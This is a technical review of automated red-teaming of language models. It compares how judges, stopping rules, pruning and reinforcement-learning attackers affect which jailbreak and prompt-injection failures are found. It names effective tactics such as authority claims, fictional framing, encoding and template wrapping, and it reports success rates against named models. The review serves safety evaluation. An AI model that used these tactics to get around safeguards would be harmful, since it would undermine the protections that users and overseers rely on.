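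Errors of this kind differ between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work showing that common judges often accept made-up answers as genuine, and suggest that attacks built from meaningless strings of characters may produce more of these answers. If so, those attacks would look more productive than they are.

A false positive does more damage when the search stops at the first success. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, and the average number of attempts fell from 22.5 to 4.4. The weaker judge was labeling failed attempts as successes, which ended the searches early. Even GPT-4 overcounted successes on some targets. On Claude 3 Opus, it counted 60% of the requests as broken by TAP, compared with 42% in the researchers' own review.

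*Agentic Security* (2026), on automated penetration testing, works through a case with 1,000 attempts. A first scorer passes 330 of them, but only 45 are genuine successes. If a search relied on that scorer alone, about six in seven of the successes it recorded would be false. A stricter judge then removes 256 of the 285 false successes.

*Agentic Security* also describes a less visible error. Most test programs record an attack as unsuccessful when a call fails, a provider blocks the reply or the scorer cannot read its format. If real successes are unreadable more often than real failures, the records understate the successes. For example, if 40% of successes and 10% of failures are unreadable, a recorded success carries only two-thirds of the weight of evidence it should. A pruning rule would count the missing 40% against the strategy. The paper proposes recording "unscoreable" as a separate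 outcome.

Some failures give no warning in the scores. A target may refuse every early version of a test with the same stock phrase and then comply with the final one. Each refusal scores 1, however close the prompt was to succeeding. TAP keeps ten of the 40 prompts in a round, so if ten have drawn partial answers, it discards every prompt that drew a plain refusal. If all 40 drew a plain refusal, TAP chooses ten arbitrarily, which removes the bias but still discards the other 30.

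The best measurements of what a faulty score discards come from mathematics, where it is easier to check whether a discarded path was sound. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared generating complete solutions independently with a search that scored partial solutions and kept the highest-scoring ones. When each method produced only one complete solution per problem, the search usually solved more problems, in some settings by over 20 percentage points. With 32 solutions per problem, the search solved fewer problems in every setting, and the gap was about 20 to 30 points on the competition problems in the MATH benchmark.

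Yu and colleagues then examined the failed searches by completing the discarded partial solutions several times to see whether any led to the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failures involved a step where the search discarded every workable path it had. The loss was larger on harder problems. For one type of scorer, it grew from 3 points at the easiest level to 24 at the hardest, and to 33 when the scorer was trained without problems from the hardest level.

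Red-teaming differs from mathematics, and a red team can often use the same judge for intermediate scores and final verdicts. But a judge facing an unfamiliar kind of failure is in much the same position as a scorer facing unfamiliar problems.

### Stopping at the first success

The toy target with four failure modes is tested again, this time in 50 scenarios with up to 100 attempts in each. The modes and their probabilities are the same in every scenario, and attempts are independent. Running every scenario to its cap uses 5,000 attempts and is almost certain to find C, but has only a 39% chance of finding D.

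If each scenario stops at its first success, the search uses about 410 attempts. The chance of finding C falls to 56% and the chance of finding D to 4%. The first success in a scenario belongs to A 82% of the time.

Stopping did not bias the search towards easy failures, since A accounts for 82% of all failures in the full run too. A single run of 410 independent attempts with no stopping rule would also have a 56% chance of finding C and a 4% chance of finding D. These chances are lower than in the full run only because the search made 4,590 fewer attempts. If it spent those attempts on new scenarios of the same kind, it could cover about 610 scenarios in total, and its chance of finding D would return to 39%.

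The loss is larger for a developer who needs to know every way a particular scenario can fail. A full run finds about two of the four modes in each scenario on average, but a stopped run can find only one.

The order of the attempts also matters. Suppose there are four strategies, each able to trigger only one failure mode. They succeed on 40%, 8%, 0.8% and 0.04% of attempts, so picking a strategy at random for each attempt gives the toy target's usual rates. An ordered search instead makes 25 attempts with each strategy in turn.

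| Search plan | Attempts used | First successes that are A, B, C, D | Chance of finding C | Chance of finding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping, any order | 5,000 | – | almost 100% | 39% |
| Stop, random order | 410 | 82%, 16%, 1.6%, 0.1% | 56% | 4% |
| Stop, A's strategy first | 125 | almost 100%, 0, 0, 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Stop, D's strategy first | 2,826 | 10%, 71%, 18%, 1% | almost 100% | 39% |

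The order of the strategies affects which modes the search reports only if the search can stop early. In that case, a search that begins with A's strategy would report a single weakness, and one that begins with D's would report mainly B. Starting with the rarest mode keeps the full run's chance of finding D and uses over 40% fewer attempts, but requires knowing in advance which mode is rarest.

Adaptive searches tend to move towards the third row of the table, because ranking strategies by past success puts A's strategy first. AutoPI also combines an ordered sweep with a stop at the first success. When each attempt is a rewrite of an earlier one, the attempts skipped by stopping early would also have been different in kind from those already made, so the early attempts are a poor guide to the rest.

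Statistical methods can handle stopped searches if the tester sets the rules beforehand. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Davidov, Feldman and colleagues count the replies to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If a prompt reaches its cap on replies without an unsafe one, the record shows only that none had occurred by then, as when a patient leaves a medical trial alive. From such records, they calculate a lower limit on the count that should hold for a given share of new prompts, such as 90%.

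The guarantee allows replies to the same prompt to depend on each other, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, and the tester must set each prompt's cap without looking at its replies. The tester can stop at the first unsafe reply, because that is the event being timed. Giving up on a prompt because its replies look safe breaks the guarantee. For the same reason, statistical methods can't correct for pruned branches.

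### One sample per test

Running each test only once, whatever the result, is also a form of early stopping. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Most attacks had success rates close to zero, and a second group had much higher rates. A single run can put an attack in the wrong group, because attacks in the low group sometimes succeed and attacks in the high group sometimes fail.

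Even 50 runs cannot reliably distinguish between attacks with success rates near zero. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 50.

Running each attack more times doesn't change the expected average success rate, but it can increase the number of attacks that work at least once. Imagine two sets of attacks, both with an average success rate of 20%. In the first, a fifth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second, every attack works 20% of the time. With one run per attack, 20% succeed on average in both sets. With 49 runs per attack, the share that works at least once is still 20% in the first set but nearly 100% in the second.

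Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models. When they raised the randomness of the replies, the single-run success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 runs rose. More prompts had moved from a near-zero success rate to a small positive one.

They also ran 160 unaltered requests 50 times each on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting, and 83% worked at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous questions about dating apps or subscription models, which accounts for part of the 83%.

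Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled more replies per request in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 100 unaltered harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and counted a model as failing on a request if any reply was unsafe.

| Target | 16 replies | 64 replies | 1,024 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 60% | 99% |
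| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 98% |

TAP, which rewrites prompts but judges each one on a single reply, succeeded on 26% of the requests on Qwen2.5-7B. Drawing 16 replies to the plain request did better. Such methods presumably discard some prompts that would have worked on another run. Hajra and colleagues confirmed this for three other attack methods, whose success rates rose steadily with the number of replies drawn to the finished prompts.

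Repetition alone also has limits. On Qwen3-32B, sampling 1,024 replies to each plain request succeeded on 56% of the requests. Adding a short fixed text to each request succeeded on 64% with one reply and 99% with 64 replies.

Testers need not always repeat their tests. Freenor and colleagues point out that every repetition takes the place of a test that nobody has tried. Their 384 attacks used 19,200 runs, enough to try 19,200 different attacks once each. If the attacker can keep producing new tests of similar quality, trying each once will find more distinct successes. Repetition matters most when the list of tests is fixed, or when testers plan to report that a particular test is harmless.

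### The case for pruning and stopping

The main argument for early stopping is that it takes fewer attempts. In the toy example, it cuts the number of attempts by 92% and still finds A and B almost surely. That makes it a good choice if the question is whether each scenario can fail at all. Jamieson and Talwalkar found that splitting the budget evenly took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error in one of their tasks. In theory, the gap can widen with the number of candidates. For *n* candidates with evenly spaced final scores, their formulas give a budget that grows roughly as *n* log *n* for successive halving and as *n*² for the even split.

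Pruning also makes deeper searches feasible, which hard targets may require. If TAP kept all its prompts and quadrupled them every round, the tenth round alone would need over a million attempts, so a search that deep must drop most of what it generates. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR, an earlier method that divides its budget among short independent chains of rewrites. TAP jailbroke Claude 3 Opus on 60% of the requests and PAIR on 24%, but some of the gain came from a larger budget, since TAP used 116 attempts per request and PAIR used 55. Even with its deeper search, TAP jailbroke Llama-2-7B on only 4% of the requests.

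A different score can also reduce the bias. Hajra and colleagues built a search that starts 1,024 replies to the same request, writes a short stretch of each, and keeps a quarter of them at each cut. It chooses which to keep by how probable the text is under the target model and how much the replies differ in meaning. They did not use a judge to assess whether replies look unsafe, because the search would inherit the judge's blind spots.

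The version that finishes 64 replies took 8–29% of the time needed to write all 1,024 in full, and broke at least 97% as many requests as full generation did on every combination of model and benchmark. Another version follows the same schedule but makes one more cut, from 64 replies to 16. Its average success rate was 83%, compared with 96% for the version that finishes 64.

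## Do attackers trained by reinforcement learning repeat themselves?

The searches described so far choose among tests that a fixed attacker can write, whereas reinforcement learning changes the attacker. After each batch of tests, the training program shifts the attacker's proposal distribution towards tests like the ones that succeeded. This shift remains when training ends.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues warned that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning ends up repeating nearly identical successful attacks. They trained several attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and computed a diversity score from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

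| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Added reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 |
| Added rewards tied to a separate goal for each test | 89% | 0.11 |
| Same, with a sequence of tests that must differ from each other | 86% | 0.15 |

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same dilemma, in which automated red teamers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. Beutel and colleagues' own methods, shown in the last two rows, recover part of the lost diversity with a modest reduction in attack success.

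The success column counts any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged, but each test also had its own assigned goal. The attacker in the second row had a 96% success rate but achieved its assigned goals 0% of the time, which is expected because its reward did not include the goals. The attacker in the last row achieved its assigned goal only 3% of the time.

### What a reward for success favours

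Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new attacker and the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that makes reward minus penalty as large as possible:

final probability of a test ∝ starting probability × exp(expected reward / β)

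If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the expected reward is the success rate. If two attacks are equally common at first and work 90% and 60% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the first ends up e³, or about 20, times as common as the second. The next table applies the formula to four strategies that each start with a quarter of the attempts.

| | Works 90% | Works 60% | Works 30% | Works 2% | Overall success rate |
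|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 46% |
| β = 1 | 37% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 56% |
| β = 0.3 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 75% |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 88% |
| β = 0.01 | 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 90% |

Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the success rate by 13 points and nearly eliminates the two weakest strategies. Before training, a tester would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success from the 2% strategy. At β = 0.1, the tester would need about a million.

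*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that under this formula no option's probability falls to zero if it started above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is mathematically correct, but most red teams can't find a strategy that takes a million attempts to appear. As β approaches zero, even this protection disappears, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that all the probability concentrates on the output with the highest reward.

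According to a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), equally successful attacks keep their starting proportions. If two attacks always work and the attacker initially writes one 99 times as often as the other, the ideal result of training keeps that ratio. The penalty can preserve existing variety, but it doesn't reward the attacker for finding more.

A larger β is therefore an imperfect remedy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not change. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replay, which rehearses kinds of solution found earlier in training, on tasks unrelated to red-teaming. On one task, a β of 0.3 preserved far more diversity than replay and solved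 slightly more problems within eight tries (83% compared with 80%). On another, the same β cut the share solved to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

The formula describes the ideal end point of training. Real training stops earlier, works from samples and often rescales the rewards, so putting a published β into the formula won't reliably give the right answer.

### Failures too rare to learn from

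Several recent attackers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of tests for one harmful goal, and each test gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes tests with positive advantages more probable and tests with negative ones less probable. If every test in the group fails, they all get the same reward, so the group provides no signal. A group of 16 tests has an 82% chance of containing mode A from the toy example, 28% for B, 3% for C (which appears once in 500 attempts) and 0.16% for D.

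Training uses many groups, so C will turn up eventually. How strongly training then reinforces it depends on the other tests in its group. If a test succeeds through C and the other 15 fail, it gets an advantage of 3.9, which is a strong push. If half of the group succeeds, seven tests through A and one through C, all eight get an advantage of 1, so training reinforces A seven times and C once. As A becomes more common, fewer samples remain in which C could appear. If all 16 tests succeed through A, the rewards are identical again and don't push the attacker to try anything else.

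In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer to write prompt injections. When it trained only against well-defended targets, its reward stayed near zero throughout, leaving it almost no signal to learn from. They solved this by training it against an easy target at the same time, so that strategies learned there could carry over. They also removed the KL penalty, because even β = 0.01 noticeably lowered the attacker's rewards.

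RL-Hammer succeeded on 98% of test cases against GPT-4o, but it tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. In one run, it put the same opening and ending around each unchanged goal, and Wen and colleagues note that a tester could discard the trained model and keep the template. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, which suggests that early luck influenced the choice. This makes sense without a penalty for repetition, since any attack that always works earns the maximum reward. A simple precaution would be to train several attackers from different seeds.

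In their transfer tests, an attacker trained on GPT-5-mini and the easy target succeeded on 92% of cases against GPT-5-mini but 0% against GPT-5. When they added GPT-5 to the training, the success rate against GPT-5 was 72%. An evaluator who used only the first attacker would have found no failures in GPT-5.

Making the attacker's wording more random does not seem to reduce repetition much. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method, AdvGRPO, tends to collapse onto a few ways of framing a request. The researchers trained three copies of an attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1 and had each write eight attacks for every test goal. The ordinary copy presented almost every request as material for a novel. A second copy received a bonus for unpredictable word choices. The overlap in wording between its attacks fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but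 its success rate also fell, from 84% to 73%. The researchers read the attacks and found more varied settings but still a narrow set of strategies. The third copy used a method that stabilises randomness without a bonus, and neither its diversity nor its success rate changed much.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse, because it favours any framing that works reliably and provides no direction towards an alternative. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording. Wen and colleagues tried several diversity rewards, and their attacker learned to game them.

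### Tava's three training runs

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives the most detailed record of attacks becoming less varied during training. A 14-billion-parameter attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, trained together in three separate runs of 12 rounds each.

The attacker trained twice in each round. Each time, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier judged the defender's replies, and each successful attack earned a reward of 1. The defender then trained once, learning to refuse attacks that had worked while still answering harmless requests. Each run had 12 rounds, which gave 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

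After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Tava's measure, *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR), compares how spread out those attacks are with how spread out they were before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between pairs of valid attacks on request b after u updates, and the sums run over the requests. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as lost only if the ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful.

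| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after round 12, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests broken by the first attack, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests broken by the first attack, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Largest strategy family's share of successes, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

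All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. Diversity did not fall steadily. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. In run 3, it started at about 1 and then fell. A team that measured diversity only early in training could have concluded that reinforcement learning increases it.

Training made the attacks on each request more alike but also more successful. Before training, eight attacks broke between 15% and 23% of the requests, depending on the run. After training, eight attacks broke all of the requests. If the partition is the list of requests, training raised coverage to 100%.

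Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. Requests for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% of successes in the first three updates to 16% in the last three, while hypothetical and fictional framing rose from 14% to 63%. Both periods had 13,824 attempts, but successes rose from 541 to 5,616, so a family's share could fall while its count grew. These shares imply that format requests rose from about 288 successes to about 882, and role play from about 21 to about 124. Only claims of authority fell in number, from about four to at most two. In these runs, the growth of the leading family did not stop the attacker from finding most of the others.

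ADR did not closely track how concentrated successes were in a few families either. Runs 1 and 3 finished with the same ADR, but one family accounted for 79% of successes in run 1, while four families shared most of them in run 3.

The experiment has several limits. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and only 25 had enough valid attacks to compare. Longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings, and attacks in two of the runs about doubled in length. Adjusting for length reduces the estimated loss from 37–39% to 28–32%, with confidence intervals that extend above 0.75. Tava decided to stop after round 12 partly for budget reasons, and after seeing that all three runs had dropped below the threshold at update 22. Stopping at a low point makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are. No run used a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether the adapting defender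 sped up or slowed the narrowing.

### GPT-Red and the choice of defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attacker model that Wallace and colleagues describe, also trains alongside its defenders, on a far larger scale. This arrangement is called *self-play*, and each iteration works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result.
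2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits one final attack.
3. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if its goal succeeds, and the defender if it resists and completes the user's task.
5. The program updates both models.

Since the attacker's reward depends on the final attack, a draft that happens to expose a second kind of failure earns nothing extra.

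In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were also more likely to collapse. Wallace and colleagues addressed this by training against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, so that no single attack would work on all of them.

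As evidence, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them. But an attacker with only one attack for each defender would produce the same result. The test shows variety between targets, whereas a red team usually has one target and wants to know all the ways it fails. To judge variety against a single target, they read the attacks and found them strongly diverse even within the same training scenario, but they don't quantify this diversity.

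They also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. They caution that its higher success rate does not make it better than human red-teamers in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

### Does an adapting defender force variety?

OpenAI writes in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that as defenders become more robust, the attacker has to find stronger and more diverse attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best numerical support for this. It compares an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained by self-play, in which a single model learns both roles. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The fixed-defender attacker used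 one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacker and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

That is a large difference, although 4.6 is still a small part of 35. The adapting defender alone was not enough to produce this difference. In both versions, the attacker and defender normally reasoned in private before writing. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning but kept the self-play, diversity was the lowest of all the methods they compared. Tava's attackers also narrowed, even though they faced an adapting defender.

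The four strategies from the earlier table suggest how both results could arise. If β is 0.1 and the attacker reaches the ideal distribution after every change in the defender, it begins with 95% of its attempts on the strategy that works 90% of the time. If the defender learns to resist that strategy, cutting its success rate to 10%, the second strategy gets 94% of attempts. If the defender then does the same to the second, the third gets 75%. The attempts spread out only once the third strategy's success rate has also fallen to 10%, with 29% on each of these three and 13% on the weakest.

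In this example, the defender at first only changes which strategy the attacker concentrates on. The attacks become varied once the defender has made the strong strategies about equally weak, and by then only 9% of attacks succeed. Wallace and colleagues describe something like the first stage in their smaller experiments, where the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. They also found that later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker did not seem to forget what it had learned when it changed strategies.

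If variety appears over the course of training, the final attacker may not show the full range of attacks that training found. A finished model can't adapt during a test, so a red team could train a copy of it as the defender, but the copy soon stops resembling the original. Late attacks might exploit weaknesses that only the copy has, while early attacks, which the copy has learned to resist, may still work on the original. It would make sense to save attacks from every stage and replay them all on the original.

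## How much coverage do exploitation-heavy searches lose in experiments?

Bandit theory predicts that a search which favours past successes will find fewer kinds of failure, but how many fewer depends on the real targets. Two prompt-injection studies from late 2026 compared exploiting and exploring versions of the same system. In both, the exploiting version had the higher success rate and the lower coverage. A third study, on jailbreaks, found that an adaptive search can beat a random one on both success rate and coverage.

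### ASPIRE's two experts

Most injection searches start from a fixed user task and a fixed harmful goal, and rewrite only the planted text. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses the goal, the user's request and where to plant the text. It begins with static reconnaissance, in which it reads the agent's specification without running any tests and lists where a stranger's text could enter, what harm the agent's tools could do, and some methods of manipulation.

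Two language-model "experts" then each propose up to eight tests per round for eight rounds. The Explore expert targets harmful outcomes that no test has yet achieved. The Exploit expert repairs tests that nearly worked, repeats successful ones, and checks whether a known failure also occurs with another method or entry point.

ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and environment (the place where the planted text sits) as one "unique vulnerability" if at least one test of it succeeds. If planted text in a calendar entry makes the agent send an unauthorised email, twenty successes with the same method count as one vulnerability. If the same method produces the same consequence from a web page, that counts as a second.

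He and colleagues ran the search with each expert alone and with both together.

| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search found 70% fewer unique vulnerabilities than the explore-only search. If both ran the same number of tests, explore-only produced nearly four times as many unique vulnerabilities per successful test.

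Part of that gap comes from the design of the experiment. The exploit-only search could use only the candidates from static reconnaissance, so it could not find anything off that list, whatever its allocation rule. In the full system, the Exploit expert also works on what the Explore expert has found. The experiment therefore compares a fixed list of candidates with a growing one, as well as exploitation with exploration.

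He and colleagues also don't say whether an expert running alone received the other expert's share of the tests. If it did not, the combined search had twice the budget, which could explain the rise from 81 to 96. The two columns also may not cover the same runs. The 52.4% is an average for AgentDojo, while the 96 appears to include a second benchmark, AgentDyn, where the combined search succeeded in 37.8% of tests.

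The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences and 40 environments but only six methods, so the count mostly reflects what went wrong and where the text entered, and much less how the attacker wrote it. When the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite replaced Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, an entropy-based evenness score fell from 0.90 to 0.59 for consequences but stayed near 0.77 for methods. A team that tracked only methods would have missed this drop.

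Success rates and vulnerability counts also ranked defences differently. PI-Guard, a trained detector, lowered the success rate on AgentDojo to 42.0% and removed 12 of the 96 vulnerabilities. MELON, which looks for actions unrelated to the user's task by rerunning the agent with part of its input masked, lowered the rate only to 51.0% but removed 18. All six methods still worked against both defences.

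### Refining one seed or sweeping a taxonomy

AutoPI offers a cleaner comparison because both of its searches had the same attacker, judge, target (Qwen3.6-35B) and cap on attempts. One search started with AgentDojo's stock injection as its seed and kept rewriting it. The other, AutoPI's broadest, tried every sub-technique and then rewrote the failed lines.

Damianakis and Psounis allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario. Refining the seed broke 67.0% of the scenarios, and its successes covered 20 of the 34 techniques. The sweep broke 42.9% of the scenarios, but its successes covered 31 techniques.

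The seed search found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts on a scenario. Further attempts broke more scenarios but added no new techniques. The sweep had found 24 techniques by 100 attempts and continued to find more. About 99% of the seed search's successes kept at least one technique from the original seed, which suggests that rewriting a working idea rarely leads to a very different one.

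The measured loss depends on how fine the categories are. The seed search covered 17% fewer classes than the sweep (five versus six), 35% fewer techniques and 55% fewer sub-techniques (35 versus 78).

The success rate barely reflects this difference. With its cap raised to 601 attempts, the seed search broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and the two searches together broke 70.6%. Adding the sweep therefore broke only about 23 more of the nearly 950 scenarios, but it added 12 techniques.

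### Concentration in the rival attackers

Damianakis and Psounis also ran three rival attackers. PIMiner prepares a library of strategies in advance, and in this experiment it did so by practising on the same benchmark and target. Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. AutoDojo has no training phase and uses a language model to optimise injections during the test.

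The success rates below compare the attackers at roughly equal compute, except for AutoDojo, which used about three times its share and skipped the hardest of the four task suites. Coverage was measured on longer runs, which gave the rivals extra attempts. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful text without being told which attacker wrote it. A technique normally counted if at least two of the three calls labelled it.

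| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep without rewrites | 24.4% | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| AutoPI, sweep with rewrites | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three suites) | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |

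CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. Five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's successes. No technique appeared in more than 72% of the full sweep's successes.

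A search with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique, so the last column compares random sets of 98 successes from each search. In this comparison, the sweep's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5. Many of the extra techniques must therefore have worked in only a few scenarios.

The choice of 98 also works against the sweep. The sweep tries the seed first, and the seed alone broke 98 scenarios, so nearly a quarter of the sweep's successes are the same stock text. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded those scenarios and compared 132 successes from each search, the sweep covered 26.0 techniques, PIMiner 20.8 and CtH 17.1.

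AutoPI might look varied simply because the same taxonomy guides its search and measures its coverage. To check this, Damianakis and Psounis also measured how varied the successful texts were using embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's texts were about as varied as those from AutoPI's sweep under one embedding model and more varied under the other. On the scenarios that the seed had not broken, the sweep's texts were more varied under both models.

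The rivals did better on the second benchmark, IPI Arena. In sets of eight successes, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and the sweep 8.8. Small samples favour PIMiner because it combined about five techniques in each text, while the sweep combined fewer than two. Combined techniques are also harder to interpret, because a label shows only that a technique was present in a working text, not that it made the text work.

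Some techniques succeeded for only some of the searches. On AgentDojo, six appeared in the sweep's successes but in none of the rivals', among them encoding, switching languages and fiction. The sweep never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, but at least one rival did. Between them, the searches put all 34 techniques into at least one working injection. CtH therefore missed 13 techniques that other attackers used successfully on the same target, and PIMiner missed 12. (A safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's, so their true coverage may be slightly higher.)

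### What the stop and the order hide

AutoPI stops at the first success, so each broken scenario adds only one successful text to the coverage count, and the sweep order helps determine which one.

Damianakis and Psounis put the techniques they thought most likely to work near the front, and most of the obfuscation techniques near the end. Early techniques are tried on almost every scenario, while late ones are tried only on scenarios that nothing earlier has broken. Of the roughly 406 scenarios broken in the full sweep, the seed broke 98, the first line written for some sub-technique broke about 133, and a rewrite broke about 175.

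This makes the success counts for techniques tried late hard to interpret. Obfuscation appeared in under 4% of the sweep's successes and 74% of PIMiner's, but the sweep's order alone would lower its figure. AutoPI still succeeded with six of the eight obfuscation techniques, while each competing method succeeded with three.

The same problem affects the 54 sub-techniques with no success in the full sweep. Some may not work on this target. Others may have come up only after an earlier technique had already broken the scenarios where they would have worked.

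Running every scenario to its cap would remove this ambiguity, but it would take about 500,000 attempts instead of 305,400, an increase of 64%. Shuffling the order of techniques for each scenario would help and require fewer extra attempts. The search would then try every technique on some of the easy scenarios, though it would probably take longer to reach its first successes.

The seed search also stops early, and on more scenarios, so its coverage may be an undercount too. Despite equal caps, it used fewer attempts than the sweep, averaging about 242 per scenario under its 601-attempt cap, compared with about 323 for the sweep.

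The list of sub-techniques the program requested is not a reliable record of what it tested. In the first pass, 27% of the successful lines did not contain the sub-technique the attacker had been asked to use.

### An adaptive search that covered more

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that an adaptive search beat random choice on both successes and variety. Their attacker receives a harmful request and a jailbreak tactic and combines them into a test. With 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, there are about 670 million possible pairs.

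In each trial, the program draws 500 random pairs. A small neural network predicts each pair's chance of success and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a form of Thompson sampling picks one pair. The program never reuses a pair that has succeeded. The comparison method, WildTeaming, picks pairs at random. Each search ran for 10,000 trials.

Larger values of the parameter λ mean more exploration. Zymet and colleagues tested an exploratory setting (λ = 1) and an exploiting one (λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for two Llama models). These are the results for Llama-3-70B.

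| | Random pairs | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity between successful requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

On all three targets, the exploratory setting found the most different requests, the exploiting setting came second and random choice came last.

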